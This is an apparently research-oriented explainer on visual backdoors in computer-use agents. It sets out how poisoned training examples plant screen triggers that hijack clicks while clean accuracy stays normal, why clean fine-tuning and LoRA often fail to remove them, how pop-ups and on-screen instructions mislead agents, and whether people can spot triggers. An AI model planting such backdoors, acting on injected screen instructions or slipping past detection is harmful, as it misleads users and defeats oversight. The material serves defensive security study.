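# Can people or benchmark tests notice a visual backdoor in a computer-use agent?

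## What is a visual backdoor in a computer-use agent, and who might notice it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks, typing and other actions. Many papers call it a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. A visual backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only when a chosen visual mark, the trigger, is on the screen. The trigger may be a small patch of noise on a button, or an ordinary app icon. On all other screens the model behaves much like a normal agent, so it is hard to say who could find the backdoor before it does harm.

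### One step of an agent

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, describes four steps: an application sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot, the model returns an action, the application carries it out, and the application sends back a new screenshot for the next round. In the documentation's example, the user wants a flight to Hawaii, and the model returns a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note of intent: "Click the search box to type the destination." The coordinates lie on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so in the example's browser window of 1440 by 900 pixels, the application clicks 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top.

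Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent page for Claude, describes nearly the same loop. Claude gives coordinates in screenshot pixels and can return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot.

Visual grounding is the step in which a model turns a description such as "the search box" into coordinates on the screen. The search box is an interactable element, a part of the screen that a user can click or type into, like a button or a link. Grounding can fail even when the plan is right, for example when the model plans to click the search box but clicks the advert beside it.

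*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers build agents. In the end-to-end design, one model takes in the screenshot, the instruction and the history of earlier steps, and outputs the action with its coordinates. In the modular design, a planning model writes what to do and describes the target in words, and a separate grounding model turns that description and the screenshot into coordinates. A developer can rent the planning model from a large company and download the grounding model from somewhere else. If only the grounding model has a backdoor, the written plan stays correct even when the click goes to the wrong place, so anyone who reads only the plans won't notice anything wrong.

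### The terms, with numbers

Backdoors are older than agents. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers by Gu and colleagues. An attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The classifier learns to link the patch with that class and assigns it to any image that contains the patch. In an agent, the backdoor causes a wrong action instead of a wrong label.

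Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write this down as a policy π, the rule that maps what the agent observes, o, to an action:

π(o) = π†(o) if the trigger t is in o, and π(o) = π*(o) otherwise.

Here π* is the agent's normal behaviour and π† is the behaviour the attacker wants. Both come from the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so the file contains no separate malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

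Real models only approximate the attacker's ideal, so researchers report rates. In an invented example, a developer trains an agent on 10,000 examples, each made up of a screenshot, an instruction and the correct action. An attacker has poisoned 500 of them by adding a small grey star to the screenshot and labelling "press Share" as the correct action, whatever the instruction was. For comparison, a researcher trains a clean reference model in the same way but without the poisoned examples. In the tests that follow, pressing Share is never the correct action.

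| What the researcher counts | Backdoored agent | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions on 1,000 screens without the star (clean accuracy) | 801 (80.1%) | 805 (80.5%) |
| Presses of Share on 200 screens with the star (attack success rate) | 190 (95%) | 2 (1%) |
| Presses of Share on the 1,000 screens without the star (false activation rate) | 3 (0.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |

Clean accuracy and attack success rate come from different screens, so a good score on one doesn't limit the other. The reference model's two presses show how often the attacker's action happens through ordinary error.

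Published attack success rates are not always comparable. Ye and colleagues count a success when the model's coordinates match the trigger's location on a given screen, while Boisvert and colleagues count each task in which the agent performs the malicious action at least once. Counting by task can give far higher figures for the same model. A backdoor that fires on 30% of triggered steps would succeed in about 83% of five-step tasks, if the trigger stayed on screen throughout and the steps were independent.

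### How a backdoored model reaches a user

Few developers train an agent from scratch, largely because of the cost. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the open agent model OS-Atlas takes 17 hours on 32 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Downloading an existing model is free. Boisvert and colleagues break the usual process into choosing an existing model, often from a public repository such as Hugging Face; collecting or buying recordings of agents at work; and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on those recordings. In September 2025, Cheng, Hu and colleagues found about 106,000 downloads of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent model from ByteDance. Each download is a copy taken on trust, but the count doesn't show whether any copy is poisoned.

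An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data by posing as a supplier of recordings or slipping poisoned examples into a public dataset, which the developer then trains on unknowingly. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker never touches the dataset. Many developers collect training data by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it uses websites. The attacker plants a trigger and an instruction on a page, the teacher follows the instruction, and the recording goes into the training set. In one of their runs, this poisoned 1,242 of 54,000 recordings. Their triggers were text rather than visual marks, but the method doesn't seem to require text.

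An attacker can also publish a checkpoint, a saved file of a model's weights, that already contains the backdoor. The backdoor may remain even after a developer downloads the checkpoint and fine-tunes it on clean data. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later adaptation.

*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of an attacker who compromises a provider, a company that serves a model over the internet. The provider's customers never hold the weights, so they can't inspect them either.

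Model cards, signatures and file hashes make a model's origin more transparent, but *Agents of Chaos* warns that they do not establish safe behaviour on their own. A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it, so a checkpoint poisoned before signing would still have a valid signature.

NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, none of which is a computer-use agent. Ye and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all built the backdoored agents they studied.

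### Attacks that need no backdoor

An agent can fail badly even if nobody has altered its weights. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) put deceptive pop-ups into two test environments. Agents built on ordinary commercial models clicked them 86% of the time on average, although human users would typically recognise and ignore them. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how current models behave.

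Malicious instructions on the screen can still deceive agents. *VPI-Bench* has 306 test cases in which a web platform displays such an instruction. On certain platforms, they deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100%. Anthropic still warns developers that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's own. Attackers can also manipulate an agent without words by using an adversarial image patch, a set of pixels computed to push an existing model towards a particular output.

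All of these work on a model as its maker released it, whereas a backdoor requires altered weights. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *IDEA*, which proposes a detector for backdoored agents.

A pop-up has to mislead the model through its content. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pop-ups' summary of the user's real request with alternatives, such as a guess at it, the attack's success fell by 61% in relative terms. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be meaningless in itself. The grey star gets its effect from the 500 poisoned training examples, so it would have no special effect on a model that wasn't trained on them.

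This suggests that anyone with a clean reference model can check for a backdoor by showing it and the suspect model the same screen. A good pop-up will mislead both, while the star will affect only the backdoored one. Without that comparison, as Kou and colleagues note, an alarm about an overlay on the screen is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

Google offers developers a scan of screenshots for hidden adversarial instructions, and Anthropic runs classifiers over screenshots for the same purpose. These safeguards are limited against a backdoor triggered by a star, because the star contains no instruction for them to detect.

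A run-time attack can lead to a backdoor if a teacher agent obeys a planted instruction during data collection. Once a developer has trained a new model on the recording, the trigger alone can set off the action, without the planted instruction. Boisvert and colleagues treat this persistence as the key difference between a backdoor and a one-off injection.

### Four chances to notice

Calling a backdoor attack "stealthy", as papers often do, means little unless the reader knows who is supposed to be looking and what they are looking at.

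A person who reviews the training data sees both the picture and the answer in each poisoned example, so the whole example has to look normal to get past them. Even if the mark on the picture is invisible, the reviewer could notice that the instruction reads "open the search box" while the recorded answer is a click on Share. Some attackers avoid this mismatch by leaving the answers correct. NIST calls this a clean-label attack, and it typically takes more poisoned examples to work. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint doesn't get to review the training data.

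Once the agent is running, its user may be looking at the same screen. Stealth at this stage is a property of the trigger, which can be either too faint for people to see or visible to everyone but not suspicious. The app icons that Luo and colleagues used are the second kind. Researchers measure this stealth with a human inspection test, in which people try to pick out the images that contain a trigger. The fooling rate is the share of their answers that are wrong.

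A user who doesn't see the trigger may still notice the agent's wrong action if it looks wrong. This can be hard to judge, because, as Boisvert and colleagues point out, the harm in an action often shows only in context in multistep tasks. The user also needs time to react. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action, because one response from the model can complete a multistep operation.

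Last, an organisation can run a benchmark before it deploys the agent. If it accepts any model that scores normally on trigger-free screens, it is running a clean-accuracy audit. Such an audit can catch availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs and which NIST observes is usually exposed by standard performance metrics. But a backdoored model can pass if the attacker keeps its clean accuracy up. Boisvert and colleagues call a backdoor "stealthy" in this sense if the agent still succeeds at its tasks and the backdoor reliably fires, whatever the trigger looks like.

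So an attack can be hidden from one observer and obvious to another. A benchmark that contains no red banners would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a bright red banner. A noise patch invisible to people may still make the agent do something that any user would question.

Software can search for a backdoor's footprint, which people can't see. A footprint is a measurable trace of the backdoor in the image, the model's internal representations or its weights. Such a detector can also flag clean steps by mistake, and the share of clean steps it flags is its false alarm rate.

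### Which agents the evidence covers

Most of the experiments used small open models. Ye and colleagues worked mainly with the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL (parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size). Cheng and colleagues used models of the same two sizes, and Kou and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters. The tests were also largely offline. The model receives a recorded screenshot and outputs an action, which a program compares with the recorded answer. The action is not carried out on a real device, and no user is present to notice anything odd. Boisvert and colleagues let their agents act in interactive environments, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but again with triggers made of text.

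Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that users in the US and Canada set up more than 10 million of Meta's personal agents in the six weeks after their launch on September 8. Muse browses the web, sends email and books travel. People use it most often for shopping, and their average purchase is over $200.

A Muse user does not pick a checkpoint from a public repository, so an attacker would have to go through Meta's own training data, suppliers or servers. None of the experiments above tested whether that would work, or whether a backdoor that can be planted in a 7-billion-parameter model could also be planted in a much larger commercial one. The screen may also become less important. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, whom Osmonbekov quotes, expects agents eventually to deal directly with businesses' agents instead of navigating every site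 as a human would.

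## How can a poisoned agent keep working normally?

VisualTrap (Ye et al., COLM 2025) provides the fullest evidence that a backdoored agent can keep working normally, at least with triggers on interactable elements. Ye and colleagues planted the backdoor in the model's visual grounding, so when the trigger is on the screen, the model answers with the trigger's location no matter which element the instruction describes.

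### What the model trains on

Each example in ordinary grounding training has three parts: a screenshot I, a description D of an element, such as "the search box", and the element's correct coordinates C. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the correct coordinates more probable. To poison an example, Ye and colleagues pasted a small patch of random noise, δ, somewhere on the screenshot and replaced the correct coordinates with the patch's own location, C′. They left the description as it was. The model then trains on clean and poisoned examples together, so as to minimise

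L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P(C | I, D) − (1/M) Σ log P(C′ | I ⊕ δ, D),

where N and M are the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, I ⊕ δ is a screenshot with the patch on it, and the model with weights θ supplies the probabilities P. The clean term is small when the model finds the right element on unmarked screens. The poisoned term is small when it finds the patch on marked ones. The descriptions in the poisoned examples vary while the answer is always the patch, so the model learns to disregard the description whenever the patch is there.

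Ye and colleagues took their data from the training set of SeeClick, an earlier agent model. That set has about a million examples, and they used a tenth of them because their computing resources were limited. Of these 101,040 examples, 65,487 taught grounding. The rest taught the model to read text, summarise screens and answer general questions about pictures. Ye and colleagues poisoned 6,551 of the grounding examples, or 10%, and left the others clean. The patch measured 20 by 20 pixels. The screens came from websites and phones, and none showed desktop software.

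The two Qwen2-VL models (2B and 7B) each have a vision part, which turns the screenshot into numerical features, and a language part, which reads those features along with the description and writes out the coordinates. Ye and colleagues made three backdoored versions of each model by training it on poisoned examples. Training could change all the weights in the first version, only the vision part in the second, and only the language part in the third.

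### Why the two behaviours barely conflict

The poisoned examples need not damage the model's grounding, even though their answers are wrong for their descriptions, because the two terms of the formula apply to different screens. The model is trained to select the described element when the patch is absent and the patch itself when it is present. These targets never conflict on the same training screen, so a model that can tell marked screens from unmarked ones can do well on both terms.

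A toy model with two weights makes this exact. Suppose it computes the score

f(x, t) = w·x + v·t,

where x is some ordinary feature of the screen and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. On a clean screen t = 0, so the score is w·x whatever the value of v. An attacker can make v large enough to overrule w·x every time the trigger appears, and clean accuracy will not change at all. Nor will more training on clean screens repair the model. Training moves each weight according to how much the error depends on it, and on clean screens the error does not depend on v. The weight stays where the attacker left it, unless the training procedure also shrinks unused weights.

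*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a general version of this argument for classifiers, describing a backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one". It depends on memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of separate sets of unusual inputs on which a type of classifier can give any answers the attacker likes while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data. A successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for images with a trigger. The theorems are about classifiers, and a grounding model writes out coordinates instead of choosing a label, but a model with billions of weights probably has spare capacity.

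In a real network, no single weight is dedicated to the trigger, so the separation is only approximate. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the separation in models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. They planted six kinds of backdoor in the adapter, the small component that connects vision to language. For each kind, they split the weight changes from poisoned training and from clean training into their main directions, then measured the angles between the two sets of directions.

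In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, most of the directions lay within 30 degrees of their clean counterparts. One was more than 70 degrees away, which makes it nearly unrelated to anything the clean model had learned. When Yang and colleagues removed such directions, the attack success rate fell to almost zero. The rate was also low when they kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the training. The backdoor is a small addition that depends on the model's ordinary skills.

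Yang and colleagues did not study computer-use agents, but the same dependence would make sense for a grounding backdoor, because to click a patch the model must find a small thing on a screen and give its coordinates, which is what the clean examples teach. The results for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, one of the extra models that Ye and colleagues tested, suggest that a model that is poor at finding buttons is also poor at finding the patch. This model had no earlier grounding training, and the short training they gave it was too little for precise locations. It found the right element only 41.6% of the time without poisoning and 41.4% with it. Its attack success rate was 60.1%, far below the other models'.

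### Results on single screens

Ye and colleagues first tested the models on ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark with more than 1,200 instructions and more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites.

| Parts trained on poisoned examples | 2B: clean accuracy | 2B: attack success | 7B: clean accuracy | 7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean reference model) | 71.0% | 3.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
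| Whole model | 71.6% | 94.1% | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision part only | 71.7% | 93.8% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| Language part only | 70.5% | 77.2% | 80.8% | 88.4% |

Poisoning the whole 7B model lowered its accuracy on clean screens by 0.3 percentage points and raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 94.8%. Four of the six backdoored models scored higher on clean screens than their reference, so the small differences look more like ordinary variation between training runs than damage from the backdoor.

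The backdoor also succeeded 97.9% of the time on desktop screens in the fully poisoned 7B model, even though the training set had no desktop examples. The success rate was lowest on websites, at 88.3%.

Ye and colleagues got much the same result from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the whole model poisoned, clean accuracy was 82.0%, against 83.5% for the reference, and attack success was 95.3%. Kou and colleagues, a separate team, later built a similar backdoor into the same model. They reported in November 2026 that it clicked the patch on 908 of 1,000 triggered steps. Their five backdoored models, each with a different backdoor, got between 85.6% and 86.8% of clean steps right, against 85.8% for the reference.

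### Does the backdoor survive when the model becomes an agent?

An agent has to do more than find an element on one screen, so Ye and colleagues used the poisoned models to build agents in both of the usual designs.

For the end-to-end design, they fine-tuned the models on clean recordings of tasks on Android phones, from the AITW dataset, and on real websites, from Mind2Web. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that takes little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. For the modular design, they did no fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and the poisoned model turned them into coordinates. The tasks came from OmniACT, which covers websites and desktop programs.

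Each triggered test screen has the patch on one element, picked at random from a list of all the interactable elements on the screen and their positions. This imitates an attacker who can place the trigger on something clickable, for example by uploading a product cover to a shop. Because the choice was random, the marked element usually had nothing to do with the task. A clean agent would still click it occasionally, so the reference rates below are not zero.

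| Attack success rate, 7B model | Clean reference | Whole model poisoned | Vision part only | Language part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITW, shopping | 2.6% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| AITW, installing apps | 0.8% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 60.9% |
| Mind2Web, "Domain" tasks | 5.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| Mind2Web, "Task" tasks | 5.7% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 79.3% |
| Mind2Web, "Website" tasks | 5.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 79.1% |
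| OmniACT, websites | 6.5% | 87.5% | 83.7% | 56.6% |
| OmniACT, desktop | 5.5% | 41.6% | 39.0% | 24.1% |

The backdoor mostly survived clean fine-tuning, and the agents did about as well as before on clean screens. On AITW, the fully poisoned agent got 63.6% of shopping steps right, compared with 61.1% for the reference, and 64.9% of installation steps, compared with 67.4%. On all three Mind2Web sets, it scored 0.7 to 1.5 points below the reference.

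These were not strong agents. On Mind2Web, the fully poisoned agent got only 32% to 40% of clean steps right, yet it hit the trigger at least 97% of the time. The backdoor task is easier because the agent only has to find a patch, whereas choosing the right step requires it to understand the request and the page. An agent can therefore be too weak to be useful and still have a backdoor that works nearly every time.

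In one published example, the patch sat on a website's "Accept All" cookie button and the agent clicked it. But the marked elements were random, so the rates don't measure how often a hijacked click would do real harm.

The attack was unusually weak on OmniACT's desktop programs, where it worked only about 40% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is resolution. OmniACT's desktop screenshots are much larger than the ones in the poisoned training data, and models of this kind shrink large images to fit a limit on the number of pixels. If a screenshot shrinks to a quarter of its width, a 20-pixel patch ends up 5 pixels wide. In a separate test, the attack stayed strong when the researchers rescaled images to between half and twice their original size, but weakened when they enlarged them much further. Unfamiliar software is probably not the reason for the weak result, since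 the same 7B model followed the trigger on 97.9% of ScreenSpot's desktop screens.

A large monitor may therefore offer a little accidental protection against a small patch, but the agent still clicked the trigger in about four cases out of ten. Ye and colleagues also found that larger patches succeeded more often, though they are easier to see.

### Why the vision part matters more

On ScreenSpot, poisoning only the language part gave a somewhat weaker backdoor than poisoning only the vision part. After clean fine-tuning, the gap was much wider, especially in the smaller model. The 2B agent followed the trigger on 16.8% of AITW's shopping screens and 8.8% of its installation screens when only the language part was poisoned, compared with 74.3% and 75.4% when only the vision part was poisoned.

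A likely explanation is that the language part receives only the features that the vision part produces from the screenshot. If training leaves the vision part unchanged, those features may barely reflect a small patch of noise, and the language part has to learn the trigger from a faint trace. When the vision part is also trained, it can learn to respond strongly to the patch, which gives the language part a clear signal about where to click.

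Tests with fainter and stronger noise also support this. The strength of the noise made little difference to the success rate when Ye and colleagues poisoned the vision part, but it mattered more when they poisoned only the language part.

Results on other vision-language models are consistent with this. *VL-Trojan*, which studies models that follow instructions about images, reports that freezing the vision part makes ordinary image triggers harder to learn. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, reports that training the vision part alone was enough for many kinds of backdoor. Two of them, one that makes the model refuse requests and one that inserts malicious content into its answers, worked almost every time.

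In the vision-only version of VisualTrap, the poisoned examples did not change the language part of the model, so anyone inspecting a downloaded copy would not find the backdoor in that part's weights.

### What further training on clean data removes

A backdoor can survive a developer's attempt to remove it by training the model on trusted data. Ye and colleagues gave poisoned models more grounding practice with clean examples. When only the language part was poisoned, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the attack success rate from about 80% to 40%. Even 50% had little effect when the vision part was poisoned.

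The toy model suggests why this is so hard. Training on clean screens doesn't change weights that matter only when the trigger is present. In a real network, those weights also affect behavior on clean screens, so training may change them as a side effect, but nothing in the process specifically weakens the response to the trigger.

LoRA brings a further difficulty. It replaces a block of original weights W with W + sΔW, where ΔW is the small add-on and s sets its scale. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied when such an add-on can overcome a backdoor in W. For a simple linear classifier, they proved that the correct answer beats the attacker's on a triggered input once s is greater than

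s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the greatest effects that the original weights and the add-on, respectively, can have on an input. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the add-on pushes towards the correct one, minus any sensitivity to the trigger. The proof requires ρ_eff to be positive. In the models examined, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, so s* was large and ordinary LoRA training rarely reached it.

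Luong and Chen also tested text models, using 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. After clean training with LoRA, the backdoor still fired on 84% to 100% of triggered inputs. After full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the range was 9% to 100%. Full fine-tuning made the backdoor fire much less often on some tasks that involved judging whether a review was positive, but on a task that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, all six backdoors still fired on more than 98% of triggered inputs.

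The main gap in VisualTrap is that Ye and colleagues used only LoRA to build their end-to-end agents, assuming that most developers lack the resources to retrain a whole model. They list this as a limitation and acknowledge that full fine-tuning might make the model forget the trigger. The text experiments suggest that full fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor a lot or hardly at all. Ye and colleagues also describe their study of defences as simple.

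Even when clean training removes a backdoor, it may also damage the model's other abilities. In Yang and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 83% for five of the six backdoors when LLaVA-1.5 captioned pictures. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions, it brought the rate below 8% for five of the six. But in all five cases the model's score on clean questions fell by at least 18 points, and in the worst case it fell from 83.6% to 8.7%. A developer who ran an ordinary benchmark afterwards would notice such a large drop and would probably go back to the poisoned version.

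### A trigger that changes with the screen and the target

VisualTrap's patch has to sit on the element the attacker wants the agent to click. The attack in *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) removes that restriction. It uses a second neural network, trained alongside the grounding model, which takes an image and a written description of a target, such as a "Buy Membership" button, and produces a faint pattern that covers the whole image. When given the altered image, the grounding model returns the location of that target, whatever the user asked for.

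The pattern differs for every screen and target, so there is no fixed mark to look for. In VisualTrap, the trigger's position determines where the model clicks. This attack instead spreads the click location through the image in a form the model has learned to decode.

This is harder to learn, and the results are weaker. On web pages from the ShowUI dataset, the attack succeeded 25.7% to 34.7% of the time across three models, while VisualTrap succeeded 88.3% of the time on websites with the fully poisoned 7B model. The models and test screens differ, so the comparison is only rough. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the number of possible targets, since one page may contain hundreds of buttons and links, many of them unlike anything in the training data. On photographs, which contain fewer objects, the attack succeeded 68.1% of the time against the most susceptible model on one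 standard test set.

Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed close to normal, falling by 1.0 to 2.7 points on the web pages. Retraining on clean data did little to weaken the attack, reducing its success rate from 66.9% to 63.6% on one set of photographs.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the pattern could mislead a model that had no backdoor. When they trained only the pattern generator and left the grounding model alone, the attack succeeded on 4.7% of web pages with LLaVA and 8.3% with InternVL. The full method, which also trains the grounding model, succeeded on 25.7% and 32.3%, so most of the effect comes from the altered weights.

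The extra flexibility requires the attacker to control the training and then publish the finished model, because the generator and the grounding model are trained together. VisualTrap only requires the attacker to get poisoned examples into a dataset that someone else will train on.

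## Can people see the trigger, on the screen or in the training data?

Whenever a VisualTrap agent's backdoor fires, the patch is on the screen the user is watching. Ye and colleagues describe their stealthiest triggers as "invisible to the human eye", but they support this with example pictures and report no test with people. The pictures show patches from 5 to 50 pixels wide and noise at four intensities from 50 to 200.

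Judging by the numbers, the patch seems small rather than faint. If the intensity is the standard deviation of the noise on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel colour values, even the weakest noise in the pictures changes a typical value by about 40. Anyone who looked straight at a 20-pixel square of such noise on a plain button would probably see it. They might overlook it on a busy page, but only a test with people can show how often. Ye and colleagues say only that the default size "balances effectiveness and visibility".

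*SlowBA* (2026), which describes a backdoor that slows an agent down when a pop-up appears, comes closest to testing whether people can see the trigger in agent screenshots. Thirty computer-science students and engineers marked each of 50 screenshots, all containing the trigger, as normal or abnormal. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

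Kappa is high when raters sort the images into the same two groups, so that figure doesn't mean the pop-ups looked normal. If every image had looked normal to most of the raters, kappa could not have risen above about 0.5, so most of them must have called at least one triggered screenshot abnormal. The set also had no clean screenshots, so the result doesn't show how often the same people would have called a harmless pop-up abnormal.

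No published study appears to have tested whether people can pick out the agent screenshots that contain a trigger when clean ones are mixed in. The evidence on what people can see comes from ordinary images rather than screenshots.

### Tests on ordinary images

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced a trigger that bends a picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. They reasoned that people are good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a bent copy of each, and shuffled all 50 together. Forty people learned how the attack works and what its images look like, then labelled every picture as genuine or altered. They were wrong about 38.6% of the altered signs and 17.4% of the clean ones, or 28.0% overall. For four older kinds of trigger, the overall error rate was at most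 7.7%.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot a trigger hidden in pictures that an image generator produces to enlarge a training set. They told 20 participants what triggers tend to look like, then showed them groups of five pictures, one of which contained the trigger. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets. On average, the participants picked the wrong picture 80.22% of the time.

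The error rates of 80% for the newer trigger and 28% for the older one can't be compared directly, because the two tests have different chance levels. Xiang and colleagues' participants picked one picture out of five, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, and they did no better than that. Nguyen and Tran's participants chose between "genuine" and "altered", so guessing would be wrong half the time, and they did a good deal better than that.

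### Eyesight and caution

Even when two tests use the same format, their fooling rates depend on both how well participants can tell the images apart and how willing they are to call an image altered. A participant who called every image altered would have a fooling rate of 0% on altered images without having noticed anything.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d-prime, written d′. They assume that every picture gives the viewer some impression of oddness, that altered pictures give a stronger impression on average, and that the viewer answers "altered" when the impression passes a personal threshold. A cautious person sets the threshold high and a suspicious person sets it low. The value of d′ is the distance between the average impressions from altered and clean pictures, measured in standard deviations. It does not depend on the threshold:

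d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of altered pictures that people call altered. F is the false alarm rate, the share of clean pictures they call altered. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If people can't tell the pictures apart, H equals F and d′ is 0.

In Nguyen and Tran's test, people missed 38.6% of the bent signs, so H was 61.4%, and F was 17.4%. This gives d′ = 0.29 − (−0.94), or about 1.2. If a person with that sensitivity saw a clean sign and a bent one side by side, they would pick the bent one about 81% of the time. In Xiang and colleagues' five-picture format, the same person would be wrong about 43% of the time, far below those participants' 80% error rate.

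| Trigger in Nguyen and Tran's test | Wrong on altered images | Wrong on clean images | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Second picture blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Added reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Bending | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Bending is much harder to see than the older triggers, but Nguyen and Tran overstate this when they conclude that their images are "undetectable by humans". The high fooling rate on bent signs came partly from caution, since participants called only 39% of the pictures altered when half were. The signs that most often gave the trigger away included a round one that was not quite round and one with a slightly curved edge.

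Participants who have stopped paying attention would also score at chance level, so a good test includes a trigger that people ought to find. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) has an example with text, in which 34 participants had to find the triggered passage among five. They did worse than chance on two of the triggers, but 97.1% of them found another one, so they were evidently trying. Xiang and colleagues give results only for their own trigger.

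In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did include obvious triggers when they tested whether people could spot altered images. Participants judged 50 clean and 50 altered photographs for each kind of trigger. They were wrong 4.9% of the time with an easily visible patch and 49.5% of the time with the new trigger, for which d′ is almost exactly 0. However, only five people took part, so even 500 answers for each trigger are weak evidence of how well other people would do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that people can still detect slight colour changes in some of the pictures.

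### What changes on a real screen

Viewers in these tests concentrate on the picture, and the trigger often changes the whole image. By contrast, a patch 20 pixels square covers about 0.03% of a 1440 by 900 pixel browser window. It is about 5 millimetres wide on a monitor with 100 pixels per inch and 1.3 millimetres wide on a phone with 400 pixels per inch.

Icons, badges, thumbnails and adverts can also draw attention away from the patch. Noise in a video thumbnail may look like poor image quality, but the same noise stands out on a plain white button. VisualTrap placed the patch on random elements in its tests, so it was probably much easier to see on some screens than on others.

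A second test of the bending trigger suggests that how easily people notice it depends on the picture. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 40 people judge bent and clean photographs, apparently of dogs. People were wrong about 42.3% of the bent pictures and 28.5% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8, compared with 1.2 in the first test. A dog has no straight edges or perfect circles that would reveal the bending. Screenshots are full of straight lines, text and flat colour, so results from photographs are a poor guide to what people would notice on a screen.

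Nguyen and Tran's participants also had an advantage that users lack, because the clean original of every bent sign was in the same set of 50. As Wang, Chen and colleagues point out, nobody in a real attack sees the poisoned image next to its clean version. An online shopper, for example, doesn't know what the "Add to cart" button looked like before someone changed a few of its pixels.

The user also has less time to notice the trigger than participants in the image tests had. In one example in *SlowBA*, an agent bought a train ticket in 8.98 seconds when the trigger was absent. It clicked the train number, selected the seats and submitted the order, taking about three seconds per step. The user may also be trying to follow what the agent is doing, while the participants only had pictures to look at.

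They had also been told to expect triggers, and in the tests with single pictures, half the pictures contained one. On a real computer, triggers would be rare. If one screen in 1,000 contained a trigger, and a user judged screens as well as Nguyen and Tran's participants judged signs, the user would raise a false alarm on 174 of every 1,000 clean screens, and only about one alarm in 280 would be correct. Users would not stay that suspicious for long, and they would miss more triggers as they became less suspicious.

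A user might be more likely to notice the trigger if it appears on a flat background, where noise is easier to see, or stays on the page for several steps. If a user had a 10% chance of noticing it on each screen, independent of the other screens, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten screens would be 65%. But someone who has already taken the mark for part of the design probably won't question it on the next page.

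Most of these differences make people less likely to notice a small patch on a real screen than in a laboratory. The size of this effect is unknown, and a lack of tests is not evidence that the patch is invisible.

### When the trigger is in plain view

Some triggers don't need to be hard to see. Wang, Chen and colleagues used image-editing models to add ordinary objects, such as a red flower or a harness on a dog, to photographs. A language model suggested objects that would suit the pictures, and another model checked that the result looked natural.

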